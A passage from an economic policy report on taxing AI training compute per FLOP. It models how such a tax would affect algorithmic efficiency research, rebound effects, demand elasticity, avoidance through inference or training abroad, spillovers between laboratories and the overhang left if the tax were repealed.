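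| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's share fits this, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share depends on a rough estimate for its video models, and would be about 12 per cent if those models were excluded.

The companies spend only part of the remaining money on experiments on algorithms. They also spend it on models they never release and on generating synthetic training data. A tax on training would not cover this data generation, because it is inference.

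These figures also measure dollars, while the tax would apply to FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to be idle more often during research, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If this idle time makes a FLOP cost twice as much in an experiment as in a final run, a tax that adds 50 per cent to the cost of the final run adds only 25 per cent to the cost of the experiment.

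Compute spending has grown quickly since 2024. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all uses in 2026, but that total does not show how much will go to experiments.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and records the computing speed of the chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The experiments on training models to predict several tokens at once took the most, 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP.

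Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of these perform the same mathematics but use chips or memory more efficiently. A developer can test such a change with a few training steps, although the test may need a large number of chips.

For the other 27, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Across the catalogue, hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips cannot explain all the growth.

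Barnett then calculated that about half of these innovations would have been possible under either of two strict caps, one limiting total FLOP to the amount used to train GPT-2 and the other limiting hardware to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A tax would be milder than either cap, because a laboratory could still run any experiment it was willing to pay for. At the hypothetical price of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP used in earlier examples, the most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue would have cost $385,000. A 50 per cent tax would add about $193,000, which would hardly deter a company planning a $100 million training run.

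But the catalogue probably greatly understates how much compute discovery takes. The published experiments for all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. OpenAI, by contrast, spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. Barnett's figures leave out failed and preliminary experiments, later tests that confirm an innovation works at scale, and the earlier research on which each paper built. They also exclude post-training and unpublished work at closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

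The half of the innovations that would have been possible under the cap on FLOP is also atypical. About half of these innovations needed negligible FLOP, and most of those save time or memory, so they would do little to reduce a tax per FLOP. All eight innovations dated 2024 used more FLOP than training GPT-2, which took roughly 10^21. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much it improved efficiency. The transformer would have been possible under the cap, but the work that corrected the balance between weights and data took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundred times the cap.

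Barnett did not model how researchers would adapt to scarcity, which could make a cap or tax less effective than the catalogue suggests. Researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for innovations that need less compute to develop. However, growing compute requirements could make a cap or tax more effective. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that needs more than negligible FLOP will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress.

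### If progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input limiting algorithmic progress. In their model, the speed at which A improves is proportional to

A^(1−β) R^λ

where R is research compute. The parameter β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much the pace responds to more experiments. In the long run, A then grows λ/β times as fast as research compute.

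They used the model to forecast time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays the first AI model that can complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

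Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not show that a shortage of experiments slows algorithmic progress, the assumption that matters for a tax on research.

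They also tried a version that gives researchers' work a weight of about two-thirds in algorithmic progress and compute one-third. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50 per cent. Most of the reduction comes directly from smaller training runs, so the small difference does not mean that researchers are unimportant.

The forecasts concern slower growth in compute, whereas a tax at a constant rate would mainly lower its level. Suppose a tax permanently cuts research compute by a fifth. Whitfill and colleagues cite a λ/β of about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that value, A eventually settles 19 per cent below its untaxed path if compute is the only input, and 7 per cent below if compute has a weight of one-third. If A triples each year, these losses amount to delays of about ten weeks and three weeks. The tax rate would have to keep rising to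 slow the growth of A permanently.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also emphasises compute. It finds that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold over its sample period, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold. This is a reason to expect a tax on large training runs to reduce capability, but it does not show how much the algorithmic improvements depended on experiments.

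### Whether researchers can replace compute

When experiments are expensive, a laboratory can hire more researchers to choose and design them better. How well this works depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If σ is zero, the laboratory needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions. If σ is above 1, it replaces compute with researchers so readily that a higher compute price reduces compute's share of research spending.

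Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. As compute became cheaper, the laboratories bought much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

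But a useful experiment may have to be larger when the leading models are larger. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10 when they measured research compute by how many experiments near the size of the leading models it could run. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

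Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes. The ratio is also far from Epoch AI's breakdown, in which final runs account for about a tenth of the total. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive.

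Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is less of a bottleneck than ordinary economic data suggest. Sceptics have borrowed an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in American manufacturing. If σ were 0.7 for AI, and compute and researchers had equal weight, even unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold with today's compute. Forethought finds this implausible because such researchers could shrink experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. It favours a σ between about 0.83 and 1, though it describes its analysis as a rough research note.

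Forethought also disputes that algorithmic progress requires near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so laboratories can run fewer of these experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the measured progress came from making training runs larger. If so, the argument is weaker, because the larger runs could have hidden a slowdown in algorithmic discovery.

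This dispute matters less than it might seem if the tax is moderate. The table shows how much the tax would raise the cost of a given amount of research for a laboratory that initially spends half its research budget on compute and then adjusts its mix of compute and researchers.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Compute 50% more expensive | Compute ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25% | 5.5 times the cost |
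| 0.7 | +23% | 3.8 times |
| 1 | +22% | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | +19% | 1.5 times |

A 50 per cent tax would make research roughly a fifth to a quarter more expensive, whichever estimate of σ is right. The value of σ is important only under a very steep tax or a strict cap.

If useful experiments do have to be close to the frontier in size, a tax that shrinks frontier runs also shrinks the experiments, which partly offsets their higher price. Suppose a 50 per cent tax leads every laboratory to shrink its final run by 18 per cent. An experiment at one-hundredth of that size also needs 18 per cent fewer FLOP, so its cost rises by only about 23 per cent.

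### Adding experiments to the one-laboratory model

The one-laboratory model left out the compute that research uses. To include it, suppose compute makes up a share s of research costs and researchers' pay the rest. If the price of a FLOP rises by one per cent, the research needed to reach a given A costs about s per cent more.

At the best choice of A, the compute bill for training still equals γ times research spending, where γ measures how steeply research costs rise with A. Let a be the percentage change in A and ε the demand elasticity. The bill changes by (1 − ε)(1 − a) per cent, as before. Research spending now changes by s + γa per cent, because experiments cost more and because the laboratory chooses a different A. Setting the two equal gives the responses to a one per cent rise in P, the price of a FLOP:

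Change in A, in per cent: (1 − s − ε)/(γ + 1 − ε)

Change in E, in per cent: −ε(γ + s)/(γ + 1 − ε)

Efficiency, A, now rises only if ε is below 1 − s, whereas before it rose whenever ε was below 1. If s and ε are both 0.5, the higher reward for efficiency and the higher cost of finding it cancel out, and A does not change. Effective compute, E, still falls in every case, and falls further when s is larger.

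There is little evidence on s, compute's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds was compute, and a tenth of that compute went to final runs, as at OpenAI, compute would account for about 64 per cent of research costs, excluding final runs. Whitfill and colleagues give compute a weight of one-third. This implies that compute's share of costs is also one-third if laboratories minimise their costs, because each input's weight then equals its share of spending.

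A tax raises efficiency only if ε is below 0.36 when s is 0.64, or below 0.67 when s is one-third. The higher value of s is less discouraging once idle chips are counted, because they make a FLOP more expensive in experiments than in final runs. If a FLOP costs twice as much in experiments, the tax raises the price of experiments by half as much in percentage terms, and 0.64 in the formula becomes 0.32.

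### Exempting experiments

A government could restore the original formula by taxing final runs but not experiments. In the table, the tax raises the price of a FLOP by 50 per cent, ε is 0.5 and γ is 2.

| What the tax covers | Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Training compute (C) | Effective compute (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | +8% | −22% | −15% |
| All compute, s = 0.33 | +3% | −19% | −17% |
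| All compute, s = 0.5 | no change | −18% | −18% |
| All compute, s = 0.64 | −2% | −17% | −19% |

With s at 0.5, a tax on final runs alone raises the laboratory's use of compute for experiments by 18 per cent, while a tax that also covers experiments lowers it by 18 per cent.

The gap between the two taxes could be larger than in these estimates. With γ at 2, the model laboratory spends twice as much on its final run as on research, whereas OpenAI spent far more on research and development than on final runs. A low γ would produce OpenAI's pattern, because it makes a large research budget worthwhile. With γ at one-third, the tax on final runs alone raises A by 28 per cent and lowers E by 8 per cent. A tax on all compute, with s at 0.64, lowers A by 7 per cent and E by 21 per cent. But OpenAI could spend this way even with a higher γ, because its research also benefits later models and makes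 its products cheaper to run.

A government that wants laboratories to train the same models with less electricity has a reason to exempt experiments from the tax, but one that wants to restrain capability should tax them.

An exemption would also be hard to police. A laboratory could train a large model, call it an experiment and use it only internally. Taxing runs by size would avoid the need to judge their purpose. If only runs above 10^24 FLOP were taxable, the tax would apply to V3's final run but to none of the published experiments in Barnett's catalogue. Large test runs would still be taxable, so if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, this threshold would not protect all the research that matters.

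### When AI systems do the research

Laboratories increasingly use AI systems to write code and run experiments. These systems use inference compute, which a tax on training would not cover. A laboratory could therefore respond to the tax by running fewer experiments and having AI systems do more work on the design of each one. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on how much laboratories spend on such inference, so the share may still be small.

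If the tax also covered automated researchers, compute would make up more of the cost of research. If AI systems did all the research, s would be 1 and the formula for A would become −ε/(γ + 1 − ε), so the tax would reduce efficiency for any positive demand elasticity. With ε at 0.5 and γ at 2, a 50 per cent tax would lower A by 8 per cent and effective compute by 22 per cent.

Automated research also creates a feedback loop, because a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips do more research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines when this loop could keep accelerating without more chips or people. AI systems have to learn to do more kinds of research task, and each unit of compute has to produce more research on the tasks they can already do. Improving efficiency alone leaves the pace of research limited by the tasks that still need people,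 and a laboratory that automates more tasks without improving efficiency has to spread the same compute across all of them.

For the loop to accelerate, doubling all the research done so far must more than double the amount of automated research that the same chips can do. Tadepalli estimates that it multiplies this amount by about 2.1, which is barely enough. The uncertainty is large, and its largest source is the rate of efficiency progress. The loop accelerates in 49 per cent of simulations. Cunningham and colleagues are more sceptical that the loop is accelerating now. They calculate that a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive, whereas a generous estimate of the recent effect is 9 per cent.

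Tadepalli's conditions for acceleration do not include the number of chips, so in that model, a tax that permanently left laboratories with a fifth less compute for automated researchers would slow the early stages but would not determine whether the acceleration happened. But Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If automated researchers still have to test their ideas in large experiments, a tax on those experiments could hold back the whole loop.

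## Whether efficiency gains would shrink the tax base

Efficiency gains could erode the base of a compute tax in two ways. Laboratories might use fewer taxed FLOP in total, reducing government revenue. Or the tax due on a model of a given capability might fall, making that model cheaper for anyone to build. Either can happen without the other. For example, if algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles and a laboratory triples the effective compute of its next model, it pays 50 per cent more tax, while a competitor that only matches the old model's capability owes half as much as before.

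### The rebound effect

When a better algorithm makes effective compute cheaper, laboratories buy more of it, which offsets some of the saving in FLOP. The size of this rebound effect depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. If A rises by 1 per cent, a unit of effective compute costs about 1 per cent less, the laboratory uses about ε per cent more of it, and its FLOP change by about (ε − 1) per cent. Doubling A therefore cuts taxed FLOP by 29 per cent if ε is 0.5, leaves them unchanged if ε is 1, and raises them by 41 per cent if ε is 1.5. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

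After DeepSeek released V3 and R1, many commentators predicted that laboratories would need fewer chips. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would instead increase spending on AI compute. They make large training runs more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model, and they make AI services cheaper, so businesses substitute them for other things, including human labour. Epoch argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods. If it is above 1, businesses spend a larger share of their money on AI as it gets cheaper. Computing hardware accounts for about 0.6 per cent of American GDP and labour for about 60 per cent, so AI that could replace workers in every job might raise compute's share 100-fold.

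Epoch AI does not treat the Jevons paradox as a general law. Most studies of modern energy use find a rebound too weak to raise total consumption. Spending on computing rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000, as prices fell enormously. The share then declined after the dot-com crash, even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that buyers had most of what they wanted, since a second mobile phone adds little to the first. If AI stalled at the level of chatbots, demand for it could be met in the same way, and an algorithm that halved the compute needed would mostly reduce total computation.

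The main evidence for a strong rebound is that spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms were improving rapidly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites a similar finding from Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains. But demand for AI was also growing for other reasons, such as better products and eager investors. If A tripled each year, compute per dollar improved 1.3-fold and training compute grew 4.1-fold, then effective compute grew about 12-fold a year while its unit cost fell about fourfold. The lower cost could explain all of that growth only if ε were about 1.8, higher than any published estimate below.

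### How much demand responds to price

Nobody seems to have measured how laboratories' demand for training compute responds to its price. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining, Hull and Sattath (2026) looked for such an estimate for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of AI training, and knew of none. The nearest evidence comes from rented cloud servers and AI tokens.

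Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many companies. Among providers selling the same open model on the same day, a provider that charged 1 per cent more sold 1.11 per cent fewer tokens. Many developers bought the tokens elsewhere instead, so demand across the whole market must respond less to price. Some of the switching was also automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses providers partly by price. They conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but allow for a stronger response over several years, as firms find new uses for AI.

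In a student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) grouped each company's models into three tiers and estimated an elasticity of 0.78. That estimate assumes the market is twice as large as the usage OpenRouter records. If the market is only one and a half times as large, the elasticity becomes 1.10, so whether demand counts as elastic depends on an assumption about customers OpenRouter doesn't observe. The blogger whoisnnamdi puts the elasticity of token demand at almost exactly one in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. The highest figure comes from a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) that halved the price of tokens, so it reflects the model's assumptions.

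| What buyers were buying | Elasticity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud servers, 2013 | 1.2 | Study cited by Hull and Sattath |
| Groups of cloud virtual machines | 0.63 to 0.94 | Study cited by Hull and Sattath |
| Cloud servers at fixed and fluctuating prices | About 0.5 | Study cited by Hull and Sattath |
| Tokens from one provider of an open model | 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues |
| Tokens from one tier of a company's models | 0.78 or 1.10 | Lisk |
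| Tokens on OpenRouter | About 1 | whoisnnamdi |
| Simulated tokens | 1.42 | *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* |

A price cut in the summer of 2026 shows how easily switching between models can be mistaken for new demand. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI discounted one model, Terra, by up to 60 per cent and another, Luna, by up to 90 per cent, and that their daily use rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold respectively. But about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and developers used them 38 per cent more per day after the temporary part of the discount ended than while it lasted.

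American companies' spending suggests weaker demand. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price these companies paid per token fell by 41 per cent between March and September. In August, the heaviest spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent. If demand were elastic and nothing else had changed, cheaper tokens would have raised their spending. However, part of the price fall came from customers choosing simpler models, and many companies had just introduced limits on AI use.

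A tax that every laboratory paid would raise costs throughout the market, so customers could not avoid it by changing supplier. The relevant elasticity is therefore probably lower than most of the token estimates. Training differs from buying tokens because a laboratory trains partly to stay ahead of its rivals. If it expects them to keep training, it may cut back very little.

These estimates put ε near 1, but do not settle whether it is above or below. Tripling A would reduce training FLOP by 21 per cent if ε is 0.78, and increase it by 13 per cent if ε is 1.11. Either change is small compared with the recent fourfold yearly growth in training runs.

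### Research that the tax itself prompts

In the one-laboratory model, a compute tax changes efficiency research in a way that shrinks the tax base, whether demand is elastic or inelastic. When demand is inelastic, the tax encourages research, and the resulting efficiency gains reduce the number of FLOP the laboratory uses. When demand is elastic, efficiency gains would increase FLOP use, but the tax discourages the research that produces them. With a 50 per cent tax and γ, the steepness of research costs, at 2, the laboratory uses 4 per cent fewer FLOP than it would under the same tax with fixed algorithms if ε, the elasticity of demand, is 0.5, and 7 per cent fewer if ε is 1.5.

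This extra loss almost disappears when the elasticity is close to 1. It is below 1 per cent at elasticities of 0.78 and 1.11, because the tax hardly changes research and any change in A hardly affects the number of FLOP. Even if research is much more productive, with γ at one-third, the extra loss is only 2 to 4 per cent.

A tax that also covers experiments can have the opposite effect on final runs. If compute is half the cost of research and ε is 0.8, the tax lowers A by about 5 per cent. With less efficient algorithms, the laboratory uses about 1 per cent more FLOP in the final run than if A had stayed the same, although the run is still much smaller than it would be without a tax.

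### Slowing AI and raising revenue

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, argues that the two aims of an AI tax conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Gordon and Patel add that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. That is true if demand is inelastic and not growing for other reasons.

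The one-laboratory model shows how much the conflict depends on elasticity. The laboratory again spends $100 million on training before the tax, and γ is 2.

| Tax on each FLOP | Effective compute, ε = 0.5 | Revenue, ε = 0.5 | Effective compute, ε = 1.5 | Revenue, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15% | $39 million | −56% | $25 million |
| 150% | −31% | $87 million | −84% | $33 million |
| 500% | −51% | $171 million | −97% | $25 million |

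With elastic demand, revenue peaks at a tax of 150 per cent and then falls, as Gordon and Patel's argument suggests. With inelastic demand, a very high tax can both halve effective compute and raise more revenue than the laboratory used to spend on training. But a real laboratory might not have the money to pay it, and demand that is inelastic at today's prices could become elastic at six times those prices.

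Critics also object that the base is too small. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, calculates that even a 100 per cent tax on the $1.4 trillion of AI spending in an optimistic forecast for the following year would not cover the federal deficit. Final training runs are only a small part of that spending. OpenAI spent about $500 million on them in 2024, so a 50 per cent tax would have raised at most about $250 million from the company, even if it had not changed its behaviour in response. This is a serious objection to using the tax to fund public services, but it matters much less if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, because a tax that stopped every dangerous training run would collect nothing from those runs.

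### The falling tax on a given capability

As efficiency improves, the tax on reaching a fixed level of capability falls, whatever happens to total revenue. Suppose a laboratory needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a certain model and pays $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP. The run costs $700 million, and a tax of $0.70 per 10^18 FLOP adds $350 million. If efficiency triples each year, training an equally capable model three years later takes only one twenty-seventh of the FLOP.

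| Years after the first run | FLOP needed | Tax at a fixed rate of $0.70 | Rate that would keep the tax at $350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | $350 million | $0.70 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | $117 million | $2.10 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | $39 million | $6.30 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $13 million | $18.90 |

This decline occurs without induced innovation, because the example assumes that the tax does not change the pace of algorithmic improvement. If the tax raised A by a further 8 per cent, as in the one-laboratory model with ε at 0.5, the bill after three years would be $12 million instead of $13 million. Ordinary progress would still account for nearly all of the $338 million fall.

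*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that cheaper hardware also reduces the cost of training. A fixed charge per FLOP therefore rises relative to the price of computing. If compute per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, 10^18 FLOP will cost about $0.64 after three years, and the $0.70 charge, which began as a 50 per cent tax, will be a 110 per cent tax. It will discourage each additional FLOP more strongly than at the start, even though the tax on training a model of the original capability will have fallen by 96 per cent.

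Tax revenue could grow at the same time. If the laboratory's largest run kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would use about 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP after three years, and the laboratory would owe $24 billion in tax on it.

### Raising the rate as algorithms improve

To keep the charge on a given capability constant, the government would have to index the rate to A, raising it as fast as A grows. In the example, the rate would triple every year and reach $18.90 per 10^18 FLOP after three years, about 30 times the price of the computing.

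An indexed tax is in effect a tax on effective compute, and it would tax frontier training runs far more heavily than the original charge. The run of 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP would owe about $650 billion on top of $22 billion in computing costs. No laboratory could be expected to train it, so the tax would act much like a cap on capability. A government that only wanted to slow growth at the frontier would need to index the rate more gently and accept that older capabilities become cheaper.

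Indexing requires an official estimate of A, and errors in its growth rate compound each year. Suppose A triples each year but the government believes that it doubles. After three years, the tax on the original capability would fall from $350 million to $104 million. If the government instead believed that A grew sixfold each year, the tax would rise to $2.8 billion. Published estimates of A's growth differ by more than the gap between doubling and sixfold growth. If some algorithms save compute only in very large runs, a single index would also raise the tax rate on small developers for gains that they could not use.

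The choice of index also affects research. If the government raised each laboratory's tax rate in line with that laboratory's own efficiency, a laboratory that doubled its A would pay the same tax on the same model, so the tax would no longer reward efficiency. With an industry-wide index, a laboratory that moved ahead of the others would still pay less tax. It would also have a reason to keep its methods secret, since publishing them would help its rivals and raise everyone's rate.

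Limits on AI modeled on arms control face a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency tripled each year, a training job that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing power to detect training at a given level of capability, or monitor a large share from the start.

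### Moving work out of the tax base

Laboratories can also cut their taxed FLOP by doing more of what the tax does not cover. No study has measured how readily they would do this to avoid a compute tax, so the points below are inferences from how AI development works.

Inference is the most direct substitute, because a model can often give a better answer by working on a question for longer. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) describes how more computing lets a reasoning model follow longer chains of thought, search more possibilities and correct more of its mistakes. Suppose the laboratory in the example could halve its $700 million run and make up for the lost quality with $400 million of extra inference over the model's life. Without the tax, halving the run would save only $350 million, so the laboratory would keep the full run. With the tax, it would save $525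 million, so the laboratory would switch. Taxed FLOP would fall by half without anyone discovering a better algorithm. The switch would best suit a model with few users, because the extra inference cost recurs with every answer.

Developers behind the frontier could also reduce their taxable compute through distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Generating those answers is inference, which the tax would not cover. Someone else might already have paid the tax on the stronger model, or its developer might have avoided the tax by training it abroad.

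A laboratory could also spend more on data, for example by hiring experts to write training examples. Unlike extra inference, this would raise A. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data in small models, which suggests that the potential saving is large.

A tax that covered inference as well as training would close some of these routes, because a laboratory would gain much less by moving computation from one to the other. It would also tax every ordinary use of AI. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that no definition would work well, because companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow one, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Irwin and colleagues are more hopeful about enforcement, noting that large cloud companies already record whether a job is inference or pre-training. Reinforcement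 learning would still be hard to classify, because much of the work in this stage of training looks like inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones.

Albrecht also expects a tax in America alone to push training runs to places such as Canada and the Gulf states. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested how much server location matters for a different tax, one on the value of AI services in the country that uses them. When the simulation moved most of the computing abroad, that tax still raised about 3.7 per cent of the country's output. A tax per training FLOP would hold up as well only if it also covered companies' training runs in foreign data centres.

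## Whether the tax could leave the risk higher than before

The tax reduces a paying laboratory's effective compute unless compute is an inferior input, which happens only with certain large research projects. But the risk depends on every developer, including those that don't pay. Laboratories learn from one another, some developers would escape the tax, and a government might repeal it while the better algorithms stayed in use. Each of these could raise some developer's effective compute above what it would have been without the tax.

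The one-laboratory model gives rough, illustrative figures. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and γ of 2, as before, a 50 per cent tax only on final runs raises algorithmic efficiency (A) by 8 per cent and lowers the laboratory's effective compute by 15 per cent. If A triples each year, laboratories normally gain 8 per cent in 27 days and need 54 days to recover a 15 per cent loss. If training runs also keep growing, effective compute rises about 12-fold a year, and these times shrink to 12 and 24 days.

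### Discoveries that laboratories share

Spillovers, in which one company's research benefits another that did not pay for it, could make a tax much weaker. Suppose ten identical laboratories pay the 50 per cent tax, each finds different improvements, and all ten immediately use every improvement. In this version of the model, A rises by 34 per cent instead of 8, and each laboratory's effective compute falls by only 6 per cent.

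In this model, effective compute falls no matter how many laboratories share their results. Laboratories do extra research only because the tax has raised their compute bills. If A rose by 50 per cent, a unit of effective compute would cost the same as before the tax, so their bills would return to the old level and they would have no reason to do the extra research. The research therefore always offsets less than the full tax, much as innovation removed most but not all of the damage from China's rare-earth restrictions. A single large discovery could still more than offset the tax, as in the case of an inferior input.

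Ten laboratories that never duplicate each other's work and keep no secrets are an extreme case. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, points out that leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, somebody leaks them, or another laboratory discovers them independently.

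Governments could also influence how much laboratories share. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four ways to treat new algorithms: publish everything, publish with some parts removed, keep them secret, or ban compute-intensive AI research so that there is little to publish. It recommends publishing everything, which would keep the public well informed about whether new models are safe. But if compute were also taxed, that policy would give every untaxed developer the full benefit of the research the tax had prompted.

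### Developers who pay nothing

A developer might escape the tax because it trains abroad or because its runs are below a threshold meant to protect small companies. In the illustration, such a developer gains 8 per cent in effective compute, or 27 days of progress, if it copies the new methods and keeps its training compute the same. It gains less if the methods work best in very large runs. If the tax covers experiments and compute makes up half the cost of research, A does not rise and the developer gains nothing.

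Pilz, Heim and Brown provide a useful way to think about who benefits from efficiency. In their model, a developer's money buys a certain number of operations, depending on the price of hardware, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance. When either the hardware or the algorithms improve, two things happen:

- The access effect reduces the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
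- The performance effect increases what a developer can achieve with a given amount of money.

Suppose a large laboratory, a medium-sized company and an individual each spend a fixed amount on training. As efficiency improves, the large laboratory is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability. The company follows, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large laboratory has moved further ahead, because the same improvements also made its models better. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first among the biggest spenders and then spread. The leaders lose this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, because the others can then catch up.

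The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects a similar pattern, in which rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier while older capabilities spread rapidly because they become cheap to reproduce.

In the illustration, a compute tax raises the cost of a unit of effective compute by 38 per cent for taxed developers, which reverses both effects, and lowers it by 8 per cent for untaxed developers, which strengthens them. A dangerous model that used to cost $100 million to train would cost taxed developers $138 million and untaxed developers $92 million.

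Whether more developers could then build the model depends on what share of them pay the tax. If twice as many developers can afford a model whenever its price halves, the number able to afford this one falls by 28 per cent among taxed developers and rises by 8 per cent among the others. The total rises only if more than about 77 per cent of potential developers are untaxed. A worldwide tax on all large runs would leave a much smaller share untaxed, but a tax in one country with a generous threshold might leave that many untaxed.

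### What remains after repeal

If a government repeals the tax, a laboratory pays the old price per FLOP but keeps its better algorithms. In the illustration, its effective compute is then about 4 per cent higher than if the tax had never existed, equivalent to about 13 days of progress. This lead would probably fade, because the laboratory has already made some improvements it would otherwise have made later, and so has less reason to do research for a while.

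When the tax is repealed, the laboratory's effective compute jumps by 22 per cent, from 15 per cent below its untaxed path to 4 per cent above it. The jump is equivalent to 67 days of progress.

People who worry about such jumps often call the potential for them an "overhang". *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines it as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The essay argues that restricting training compute leads to unusually fast progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or laboratories find a way around it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been.

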